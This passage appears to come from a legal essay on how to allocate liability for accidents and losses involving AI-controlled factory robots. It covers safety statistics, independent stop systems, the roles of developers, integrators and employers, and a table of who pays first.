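The figure is also hard to interpret because, according to 宋 (2026) in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, the companies had not disclosed how many trials there were or how long they lasted. If the robots succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts, their true success rate could plausibly be as low as 80 per cent, whereas with 2,400 successes in 2,500 attempts it would almost certainly be above 95 per cent.

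A court or an insurer would want to know how many hours the robots had worked with people within reach, and how often they touched someone, how hard, and where on the body. It would also want to know about near misses, emergency stops and times when staff switched off a safety function. The records should show which version of the model was running. They should also include enough information to compare the robots with the people or older machines that did the job before, since moving heavy parts by hand also injures workers.

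Manufacturing Dive reports that researchers found 77 robot accidents, causing 93 injuries, in OSHA data for 2015 to 2022. We can't tell from those totals whether robots are dangerous without knowing how many hours people spent near them.

Serious injuries should be rare, so it takes a long time to show directly that a robot is safe. By the same arithmetic as for the drug pump, showing that a robot seriously injures someone less than once in a million hours would take about three million hours of operation without such an injury. A hundred robots each working 6,000 hours a year would need five years to accumulate those hours, and the developer would have replaced the model several times by then.

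Safety engineers deal with an unpredictable main controller by using a separate, simpler system to stop the robot's arm. They can estimate how often the parts of that system will fail. A common requirement for industrial robots allows no more than one dangerous failure of the safety function in a million hours. An insurer could then price the risk from the tested stop system and the layout of the workspace, even if nobody could predict every movement the model might choose. The failure estimate is less useful if a learned vision system decides when to stop, because recognising people is then part of the safety function.

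宋 reports that Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said a few weeks of further training had greatly improved the model's performance, which fell only slightly when the model moved to the real production line. The improvement helps Mercedes, but in a lawsuit it would also be evidence that whoever did the training took a substantial part in the integration. If Google DeepMind helped with the training, it would find it hard to argue that its model was a standard part in a machine that others had designed.

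### Workers, bystanders and lost production

Workers' compensation should remain the first source of payment for injured workers, because they can receive it without suing. It is harder to decide what third parties should owe in addition. Strict liability for the developer suits cases where the model makes a movement outside its task or permitted space, since nobody benefits from such movements and investigators can identify them from a log. The worker would not have to prove that training the model differently would have prevented the accident.

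That rule would not have helped Holbrook's family, because the robot that killed her was delivering a part to the right place. Her family would need a design claim against the company that planned the zones. Her case also shows why the employer should bear part of the cost. Minnesota's approach gives the worker full damages and still makes a careless employer contribute, up to the amount it owes in workers' compensation benefits. States could raise that limit for employers that disable a safety function, because the benefits they owe may be small compared with the harm.

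Bystanders, such as delivery drivers, visitors and neighbours, can sue the plant's owner. The rule suggested for hospitals would also suit these claims, with the owner paying first and then recovering the developer's share. But California usually stops employees of outside contractors from suing the company that hired their employer, because they already receive workers' compensation. A technician whom the integrator sends to repair a robot may therefore have to sue the robot's maker or the developer instead.

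| Who suffers the loss | First source of payment | Further liability |
|---|---|---|
| The plant's own worker | Workers' compensation | Developer, strictly, for movements outside the task or permitted space; integrator for unsafe design; employer contributes |
| Visitor or neighbour | The plant's owner, if the act would have been negligent for a person | Developer or integrator repays its share |
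| Plant that loses only production | Its own insurance, if it has suitable cover | Whatever the contract provides |

A plant that loses only production has the weakest case for a special rule. It can use the 96 per cent figure to estimate, before it buys, what the other 4 per cent will cost. It can also ask for a trial run, negotiate a guaranteed success rate and insure against stoppages. Tort law mostly excludes purely financial loss anyway, so such disputes depend on contracts and sometimes on fraud. In *FitzThors Engineering Inc v Kuka Robotics Corp*, an integrator that was automating a manufacturer's production sued the robot company Kuka for fraud over a sale of machinery, and Thrash (2026) let part of the case continue.

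Customers further along the supply chain are less able to recover their losses. If a faulty robot had stopped the hitch line in Ionia without hurting anyone, Ford might have had unfinished pickup trucks but no contract with the robot's maker or software developer. It could still claim against its own supplier if their contract covered late delivery, or keep a stock of hitches to guard against delays. Either is cheaper than making a developer liable to every company waiting for a part.
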